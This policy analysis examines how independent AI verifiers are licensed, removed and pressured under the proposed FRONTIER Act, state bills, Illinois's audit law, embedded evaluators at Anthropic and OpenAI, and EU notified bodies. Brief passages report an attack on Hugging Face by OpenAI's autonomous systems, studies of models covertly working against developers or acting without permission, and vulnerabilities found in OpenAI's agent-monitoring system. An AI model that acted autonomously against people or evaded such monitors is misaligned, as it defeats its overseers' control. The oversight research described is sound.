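Suppose an IVO reports that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are too weak and recommends a stronger filter. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. If it never installs the filter, the IVO has a good defense. If it installs the filter and the model still gives dangerous help, the defense fails because the recommended fix was inadequate. The defense also fails if the IVO did not report the weakness because nobody could have detected it at the time, so even a careful IVO could lose its license.

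The defense protects verifiers from clients that ignore them, which matters when the client chooses and pays the verifier. But it also gives an IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness and attach a costly fix to each. Developers would ignore some of these recommendations, and the Under Secretary would have trouble picking out the serious ones.

An IVO that discovers its own mistake is in a worse position. It must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid. Filing on time satisfies section 5, but the report may show that the original assessment was deficient, which could defeat the defense. Failing to file would violate section 5, and that violation is also a ground for revocation. The regulations could encourage disclosure by treating a prompt correction as a reason not to revoke, at least where the developer fixes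 the fault before it does harm.

### Expert panels

The regulations must include procedures for forming expert panels, each focused on one or more specific catastrophic risks, to advise the Under Secretary on issuing and revoking licenses. This avoids the Chamber of Commerce's objection to California's proposed commission, because each panel can specialize. For example, a panel of virologists could judge an IVO's tests for biological weapons, and another panel its work on cyberattacks.

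The panels would only advise. The bill does not specify who may sit on them or whether they must publish their advice, and it does not expressly require the Under Secretary to consult one before a revocation. Conflicts of interest are likely, because many of the people who understand these tests work for developers or for other IVOs. A panelist who works for a rival IVO might help their own firm win clients by recommending revocation.

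### What section 5 leaves open

Section 5 sets no license term or renewal procedure. It does not mention suspension and sets no fines for IVOs; the civil penalties of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers. An IVO may not knowingly misstate or omit anything material in a report, but the bill's only sanction for doing so is loss of its license. The Under Secretary must write rules on when to require corrective action, and those rules could provide milder measures for faults outside the six findings.

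The section also gives an IVO no hearing or appeal, even though the IVO could lose its entire business. Developers have safeguards that IVOs lack. Section 8 allows the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a developer that receives a provisional order can apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days. The developer can also see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that the evidence supports it.

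An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. It remains fully responsible for the result, and the subcontractor must meet the same obligations for its share of the work, including those on qualifications and conflicts of interest. If several IVOs relied on the same biology laboratory, carelessness there could therefore endanger all their licenses. The bill does not bar a removed IVO from returning as a subcontractor. Allowing this would keep scarce expertise in use during a transition, but it would also let a dishonest firm keep working under another IVO's license.

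A developer can change its IVO without giving the Under Secretary a reason. The outgoing IVO does not have to explain its departure or brief its successor. The Under Secretary might not learn of the change until the developer's next post-assessment report, which names the IVO and could come six months later. Section 4 bans tying payment for compliance audits to their results. Section 5 has no such ban, although the conflict-of-interest regulations could add one.

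The bill neither cancels a removed IVO's earlier reports nor requires anyone to review them. Developers and IVOs must each keep the unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years, so a successor could work from the developer's copy even if the removed IVO refused to cooperate. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment of the areas the removed IVO had covered.

The IVO's legal immunity would outlast its license as well. It would cover claims for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model that the IVO assessed, if the IVO was licensed "at the time of the assessment". The only exception is death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $2 billion in property could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. The business could still sue the developer, because the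 bill gives developers no similar immunity.

### Notice and a chance to comply

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, partly makes up for the missing hearing. Later statutes displace it only if they do so expressly, so its provision on licenses, 5 U.S.C. 558(c), would apply to IVOs.

Before an agency begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a license, section 558(c) requires it to give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action. The agency must also first give the holder an opportunity to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying.

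The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The willfulness exception would cover an IVO that invented test results. The safety exception could cover many cases, because everything an IVO does concerns catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would still have to justify denying a particular IVO a few weeks' notice, which would be difficult if the fault were a late opinion.

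A chance to comply helps an IVO more with some findings than with others. An IVO that has lost its independence can cut its ties with the developer concerned, and one with obsolete methods can adopt new ones. But the finding on failed models covers models that "have failed", and an IVO cannot undo a past failure. An IVO facing this finding would have to argue that it already complied, most likely by relying on the defense for verifiers that gave warning.

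Section 558(c) does not entitle the IVO to a hearing with witnesses. The Administrative Procedure Act requires a formal hearing only when another statute calls for one, and the FRONTIER Act does not require one for IVOs. Constitutional due process would probably guarantee some chance to answer the charges, and a federal court could set aside a revocation that was arbitrary or contrary to law. The Under Secretary would do better to write a hearing into the regulations than leave the courts to decide what fairness requires.

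Section 558(c) also affects expiry. If the regulations set a fixed term and an IVO applied for renewal on time, its license would continue until the agency decided on the application, so the Under Secretary could not remove a weak IVO just by waiting for its term to end.

### Why rare failures are a poor test of a verifier

Removing a verifier when models it verified fail catches few bad verifiers if failures are rare. If each model has a probability *p* of failing visibly, and failures are independent, the chance that none of *n* models fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

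Suppose a careless verifier clears 20 models, each with a 2% chance of visible failure. The chance that none fails is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the verifier would probably have a clean record. A careful verifier that clears 20 models, each with a 0.5% chance of visible failure, has about a 10% chance of at least one failure.

| Models cleared | Careless verifier has no failures | Careful verifier has at least one |
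|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 2% |
| 20 | 67% | 10% |
| 150 | 5% | 53% |

Waiting for more evidence does not solve the problem. After 150 models, the rule would have removed nearly all careless verifiers, but also more than half of the careful ones. The bill covers only a handful of developers, so an IVO might need many years to assess 150 models.

Suppose the Under Secretary initially thinks an IVO is equally likely to be careless or careful. If the IVO verifies 20 models without a failure, the probability that it is careless falls only from 50% to about 42%. With at least one failure, it rises to about 78%. A failure is therefore a good reason to investigate, but if it led automatically to removal, more than one in five of the IVOs removed would be careful.

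These figures probably overstate how well the test works. Models from one developer share training methods and safeguards, so their failures are likely to happen at the same time. A careless verifier could then go even longer without any failure, until several models failed at once. Disasters on the scale the bill defines should also be much rarer than 2%.

Inspecting the verifier's work produces evidence much faster than waiting for someone to get hurt. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that a careless IVO skips or botches a required step in 30% of its assessments and a careful one does so in 3%. If an inspector reopened ten assessments from each and treated two or more faulty ones as grounds for serious action, the inspector would flag the careless IVO about 85% of the time and the careful one about 3% of the time. US regulators already inspect samples of audit firms' work in a similar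 way.

An inspector can check whether the IVO ran the tests in its plan, recorded the results and reported the bad ones, even where no validated test exists to show that a conclusion was wrong. The Under Secretary could do this under the FRONTIER Act, through access to supporting material and through repeat assessments. The bill sets no minimum number of inspections, which is a more serious weakness than any of the gaps in the grounds for revocation.

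### Mandatory revocation when there are few verifiers

The case for mandatory revocation is that it limits favoritism. A developer with political influence might lobby officials to let a lenient IVO keep its license, and an official with no discretion can reply that the law requires revocation. IVOs would also know in advance that they cannot negotiate to keep their licenses after a serious breach.

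An IVO that loses its license is hard to replace. Suppose three IVOs each serve two very large developers. If one loses its license, each of the other two has to take on a third developer, which increases its work by half and requires access to more closely guarded technology. They may lack the staff or have conflicts of interest with the new client. Until a replacement starts, nobody carries out the continuous assessment that the bill requires, and the affected developers have no IVO to warn the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

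Revoking an IVO's license can also expose the developer that hired it to penalties. The bill allows for an initial shortage of IVOs by giving developers a year to hire one after the Under Secretary licenses the first with capacity for new work. It has no equivalent grace period after a revocation, so a developer that spent 60 days looking for a new IVO could in theory face up to $60 million in penalties. The Attorney General could choose not to seek them, but a company should not have to rely on that.

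The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke after a finding, but it doesn't require anyone to make the finding. If revocation would leave two major developers without a verifier, officials would know that in advance, and their easiest course would be to keep investigating or to describe the fault as something less than a finding. They would still have discretion, but it would be harder for Congress and the public to see.

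Mandatory revocation makes sense for an IVO that deceived the government or gave up its independence, but the Under Secretary needs a range of responses to failed models and missed deadlines. The regulations could soften the rule by delaying when a revocation takes effect and by requiring each developer to arrange a second IVO in advance. The bill would also provide early warning of a shortage by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

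### The June draft and the state bills

H.R. 9925 grew out of a much broader proposal (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a draft for public comment on June 4, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Under that draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the IVOs.

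The draft's official summary, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, states that licenses "may be revoked" for material failures of independence, obsolete methods or noncompliance, which suggests that CAISI could have chosen whether to revoke them. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, allowed it to charge IVOs and developers fees, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act made revocation mandatory and dropped the dedicated funding, so the Under Secretary would possibly have less money to determine when a license must be revoked.

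The draft required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have an IVO. H.R. 9925 raised the threshold, so fewer companies need one. This eases the shortage of verifiers but leaves fewer customers to support them.

State bills vary more in who can revoke than in the reasons for doing so.

| Proposal | Who revokes | Must or may | Grounds | Chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
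| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Must | Six findings | Notice and chance to comply under 5 U.S.C. 558(c) |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | May | Lost independence, obsolete methods, noncompliance | 5 U.S.C. 558(c) would presumably apply |
| Ohio HB 628 | Attorney general | Must | Five, including harm from a verified model | Attorney general may allow a cure if the public interest requires it |
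| Virginia SB 384, as introduced | State information technology agency | Must | Nearly the same five | Agency may allow a cure if the public interest requires it |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Commerce commissioner | Must | Nearly the same five | Commissioner may allow a cure |
| New York S10373 | State office that oversees frontier developers | May | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) are clearly variations on one text. All three would require revocation for a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, or material harm from a verified system. None provides a right to a hearing, although each state's general administrative procedure law may do so.

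The ground of material harm is cruder than its federal counterpart. An IVO in these states could not defend itself by showing that it had warned the developer, and the calculation on rare failures applies fully. It is also hard to see how an IVO could cure an injury that has already happened. It could improve its methods, but the wording lets the official decide whether to accept that as a cure.

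The state bills are better designed on other points. Each license would name the risks the IVO may verify. IVOs would have to report aggregate results every year, a duty California dropped, and list the systems they had verified. Ohio and Virginia would spend part of the license fees on auditing the IVOs.

The Ohio and Minnesota bills also address assessments made under a plan that is later revised. An IVO could change its methods as soon as it notified the state, and the state would have six months to reject the change. After a rejection, the IVO would have 30 days to revise its plan and decide whether systems assessed under the previous plan needed another assessment. Neither bill applies this procedure after a revocation, when it would be needed more.

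Verification would be voluntary in Ohio and Minnesota, but clients could still be harmed if their IVO's license were revoked. Both bills create a presumption against liability for injuries if a licensed IVO had verified the system "at the time of the plaintiff's alleged" injury. This could mean that the verification must still be in force at that time. On a stricter reading, the IVO must also still have its license, so all its clients would immediately lose protection if it were revoked. Lawmakers could avoid litigation over this by specifying which reading they intend and adding a transition period.

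Ohio's presumption would be especially hard for injured people to overcome. They would need clear and convincing evidence of misconduct by the developer or deployer, such as misleading the IVO or ignoring a fix it prescribed. Proof that the IVO had been careless would not be enough, so a developer facing a lawsuit would benefit from a careless IVO's verification as long as the IVO kept its license.

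New York's bill is closer to the federal one, because it would compel large frontier developers to hire a verifier every year. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would let them choose any verifier until January 1, 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The state would have until July 1, 2028 to write rules on accreditation, including when and how to revoke it. Before 2029, the state would have no effective way to exclude a bad verifier, because verifiers would not yet need accreditation. Developers could dismiss a verifier at any time, even if it did good work.

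The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* dropped the licensing plan and instead directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs was feasible. The commission had to consider the risks of AI, the available ways of measuring them, existing standards, other states' practices and the cost. If it favored a framework, it also had to evaluate licensing and whether a state agency could run it. Its report was due on November 1, 2026. The law did not require the commission to consider how the state should remove a verifier or what should happen to the verifier's clients afterward.

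The FRONTIER Act would override some of these plans. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including the independent verification of catastrophic risks. New York's compulsory verification would probably be barred. Ohio's and Minnesota's voluntary licenses and California's designations place their duties mainly on the verifier, so they would have a better chance of surviving. A verifier could then hold a federal license and several state ones, and the U.S. House bill does not require the Under Secretary to tell the states when it revokes the federal license.

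## AI evaluators that the developer hires and can dismiss

Illinois requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the state doesn't appoint the auditors or have a procedure for removing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily gone further by letting evaluators work inside their offices under private agreements. In both arrangements, the developer chooses the verifier and can replace it, and the verifier's main protection is being allowed to share some information with the public.

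### The Illinois audit law

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the requirement to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

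The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes this framework itself, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak one. The same is true of the compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act.

The Act has only a few rules on who may do the work:

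- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

The Act does not define "financial interest". A shareholding clearly counts, but a large consulting contract might not. The Act also does not stop an auditor's staff from taking jobs with the client afterward.

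The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must explain any material deviations from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

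The developer must, within 30 days of receiving the report, publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper points out that the state has no explicit right to see the full report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if officials obtain them, so legislators evidently expected that officials sometimes would.

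### Dismissal under the Illinois law

No official can disqualify an auditor under the Act. There is no license to revoke, and the penalties apply only to developers. A developer that fails to have an independent audit "as required" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, and the Attorney General could argue that an audit by a conflicted or incompetent firm does not meet the requirement. If a court agreed, the developer would probably have to find another auditor, but the rejected firm could keep auditing other developers.

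People harmed by an AI system cannot sue under the Act, but it preserves their remedies under existing law. The Act gives auditors no immunity, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from most claims.

A developer does not have to announce or explain a change of auditor, although US public companies must disclose a change of financial auditor. A careful reader could notice the change by comparing the auditors named in two years' reports, but a dismissal in the middle of an audit would be much harder to detect. Suppose an auditor's draft concludes that a developer skipped its own safety tests before releasing a model. The developer dismisses the auditor in October and hires another, which completes a favorable report in December. The duty to publish starts when the developer receives "the audit report", and the first auditor never delivered one.

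The Act prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, but keeping quiet about a dismissed auditor probably does not count as a statement. The Act also allows the developer to impose confidentiality terms, which might stop the auditor from telling anyone. The whistleblower protections cover employees who manage the risk of safety incidents, but they do not mention auditors.

The emergency management agency could partly solve this problem without new legislation. From January 1, 2027, every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with "all the information required by the Agency" and renew it after any material change. The agency could arguably require the statement to name the auditor and explain why the previous one left. It would then learn of dismissals, though it could not reverse them.

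### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

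Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

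OpenAI's program is more fragmented. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16, each with its own subject:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
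- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- **Goodfire**, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire fits the idea of an independent verifier least well, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests some independence, but it still has to assess a company that might buy it, which is unusual for an auditor.

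Apollo's rights to publish are narrower than its "employee-like access". It will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a point. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

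Two of the OpenAI assessments have a published length. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms but includes no rule on ending the pilot early or replacing Transluce. OpenAI's announcement has protocols on scope, security, disputes, employee interviews, conflicts of interest and publication, but no separate one on termination or replacement. Amodei promised "ongoing" access but set no minimum period.

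### Pressure without dismissal

A client can usually influence an evaluator without dismissing it. Transluce's agreement leaves the client many decisions besides dismissal, some of which come with some protection.

| OpenAI's decision | Term of the pilot | Protection for Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI approves or declines further requests | Transluce will publish the requests and the answers |
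| Staff | OpenAI must approve the embedded team | Transluce can escalate disputes to executives and a board committee |
| Redaction | OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions | Transluce can disclose that redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Scope | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | The board committee receives the full findings |
| Renewal | Both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027 | None announced |

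Renewal is probably the most powerful of these. A six-week period starting in early December ends in mid-January, so Transluce may still be writing its report when it negotiates for broader access. Even without a threat from OpenAI, Transluce would know that it might lose the next assessment if its report were harsh, and that OpenAI could attribute the refusal to a change of priorities.

Limited access can weaken an assessment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that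 it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

The best evidence that clients influence evaluators comes from METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But until a company approved the disclosure of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR revealing that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

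METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected both this exit option and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Omitting weak claims is ordinary caution, and METR stood by its conclusions. But this kind of caution tends to favor the client, because an equally weak flattering claim would not have put a relationship at risk.

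Publication rights can also differ from one engagement to the next. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post, although OpenAI had no such right over the industry-wide report a few months earlier. Unless a law or an industry standard guarantees a concession, an evaluator has to negotiate it again in each new agreement.

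### What can limit the client's power

The right to publish is the strongest protection that evaluators have so far, and METR has used it against Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

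In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR had also assessed the scope and justification of Anthropic's redactions in an earlier review of a risk report (METR, 2026). A client that redacts too much therefore risks public criticism for doing so.

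In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that it is. He argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to the people it evaluates. METR has acknowledged such ties and that it shares a research center with some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

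METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is good evidence that it can criticize a client, but Gyges is right that it lacks the legal power of a government bank examiner. A bank cannot dismiss an examiner for writing an unwelcome report. METR can publish its objections, but it cannot make Anthropic change a model or continue giving it access. The right to publish also helps less if the client ends an assessment before the evaluator has findings. Agreements should therefore specify that the right survives early termination and covers unfinished work.

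Independent funding makes evaluators less dependent on developers' fees. METR's *Updates* reported in August that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing one developer would probably not bankrupt it. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Access is a bigger source of pressure on these nonprofits than fees, because donations can replace a lost payment but only OpenAI can let them examine its unreleased models.

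The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would matter more for the commercial firms that may do Illinois audits. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. The legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge and have the agency assign the auditors. Both parts are necessary, since a strict firm paid from a common fund could still lose work if developers chose their auditors. For nonprofits that refuse fees, the fund could pay for computing instead.

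Fixed terms protect an evaluator only if the developer cannot end them early without a good reason. A short term may increase the pressure to please the developer, because the evaluator soon has to ask for another. A three-year term with no immediate renewal would avoid this, since the evaluator could not earn a second term right away by writing a lenient report. But the developer would need several qualified evaluators to rotate between, and there are few.

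Requiring a public reason for dismissal would be easier to introduce. The developer would announce within a few days that an evaluator had left and explain why, and the evaluator could reply despite its confidentiality agreement, as long as it revealed no protected secrets. The rule should also cover major cuts in access and decisions not to renew, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by letting the evaluator's contract expire.

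### The developers' case for keeping control

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It offers evaluators deep access instead. This only works if evaluators can keep secrets, and an evaluator with several clients is an attractive target. METR has handled non-public information from four competing developers, so one serious breach could expose all of them.

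METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, someone stole a key to its account for using public models and consumed a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reported that it has six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for its most sensitive projects. A developer could reasonably want to inspect such arrangements before sharing its most valuable technology.

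Some findings can also be dangerous to publish immediately. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Publishing the details of such vulnerabilities before OpenAI could fix them might help someone exploit them. Delaying publication is sensible in these cases if the delay has a deadline, because an open-ended delay would effectively let the developer veto publication.

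OpenAI also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. That is a fair reason to start with short pilots and limited access, but a weaker reason to leave the dismissal rules unwritten, because the two sides are most likely to discover during a pilot that they cannot work together.

These concerns justify screening staff, keeping files on site, redacting secrets, and cutting off an evaluator immediately after a suspected leak. But the developer need not be the only judge of whether the leak happened. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce sends disputes about access and redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is a useful check on managers, but it is still part of the organization being assessed. An outside arbitrator with the necessary security clearance could examine the evidence of a leak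 without making it public and restore the evaluator's access if the accusation proved false.

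## EU notified bodies, from breast implants to AI

The European Union has relied on private product certifiers since the early 1990s. A manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier, known as a notified body, much as AI developers choose and often pay their evaluators. But a notified body needs a designation from an EU member state, which can withdraw it. A fraud at a French maker of breast implants showed how little this oversight protected patients. The EU then tightened its medical device rules, and the AI Act of 2024 copies parts of them almost word for word.

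### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a notified body's approval to sell its implants in the EU. It hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first certified PIP in 1997. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the implants' design file, which named an approved medical-grade gel. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that TÜV Rheinland also had to audit PIP's quality system, meaning the procedures that were supposed to make each implant match the file.

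PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial gel and its paperwork. The auditors never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. If they had compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold, they would have had a good chance of discovering the fraud.

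The French medicines regulator discovered it instead. Its inspectors went to the factory in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants were rupturing, and found the unapproved silicone. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and a French court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison. About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017), though other estimates reach 400,000.

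TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it. The notified body kept its designation, and Germany later designated it again under the stricter rules that followed the fraud.

### Why French and German victims got different results

PIP was insolvent, so many victims turned to TÜV Rheinland for compensation. One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud became public, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). She claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV Rheinland would have noticed the wrong silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

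The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. This rule is weak protection against fraud, because a certifier that never looks at invoices or devices is unlikely to find such evidence.

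The court held that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether users could sue (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). DW overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had cleared TÜV Rheinland of liability.

Schmitt lost in Germany in June 2017 because the court saw nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious, and so found no breach of duty. In 2020 the same court held in another case that the rules on notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that a body that breaks them can therefore be liable. This was an important change in principle, but a patient still had to prove the breach.

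The French cases lasted longer, and courts reached conflicting rulings. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to more than 1,600 women. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, but France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. In 2017, the Toulon court also ordered provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 more women. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021, and further appeals followed.

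Two things explain most of the difference. French law generally lets people outside a contract sue if its poor performance harmed them, whereas a German claimant had to show that the contract or a specific rule was meant to protect her. The courts also saw the facts differently. In France, the victims' lawyers argued that PIP's records showed far too little approved gel for its output. Such a shortfall would count as evidence of a problem even under the EU court's narrow test.

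The AI Act has no rule on when a person harmed by a certified system can sue the certifier, so victims in different countries could again get different results from the same faulty certificate. The Act does require notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. Victims would still be better off than under the FRONTIER Act, which would give verifiers immunity from most claims.

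### Stricter rules and fewer notified bodies

The EU made its first changes in 2013. Officials from the European Commission and other member states began to join the home country's authority when it assessed a medical notified body. These joint assessments made it harder for a country to be lenient with a certifier that was also a local employer. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years.

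The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, made both practices compulsory, though it required unannounced audits only once every five years. During these audits, the notified body must test samples of finished devices or samples from the production line. One such test might have exposed PIP's fraud.

The regulation also ended every existing designation, so any notified body that wanted to keep certifying medical devices had to reapply and pass a joint assessment. Each body had to prove that it was good enough, so the authorities, unlike California's agency under SB 813, did not have to show grounds for removing a weak one.

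Stricter oversight led to a severe shortage of notified bodies. The EU had roughly 80 medical notified bodies at the time of the PIP scandal and fewer than 60 when the regulation was adopted. Some of the weaker ones gave up or lost part of their scope during the joint assessments. When the new rules began to apply in May 2021, only 20 bodies had been redesignated. By January 2023 there were 36.

According to Commission figures from late 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation and received 1,990 certificates. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Thousands of old certificates were about to expire, and hospitals feared losing devices that had nothing wrong with them. In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. To get the extra time, a manufacturer needed an agreement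 with a newly designated body by September 2024.

As part of its effort to protect patients from weak certifiers, the EU therefore kept the old certificates in force for longer, including some that those certifiers had issued. This was probably the least harmful choice by 2023, but starting redesignation earlier would have made it less necessary.

### Who needs a notified body under the AI Act

The AI Act requires far fewer companies to hire a notified body than people often assume. Article 43 sets out the rules for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as amended this year.

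- **Biometric systems**, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless the company has fully applied official EU standards or specifications. If it has, it may assess itself.
- **Most other listed uses**, including hiring, education and credit scoring, need only a self-assessment.
- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices, follows the rules for the product, which often require a notified body.

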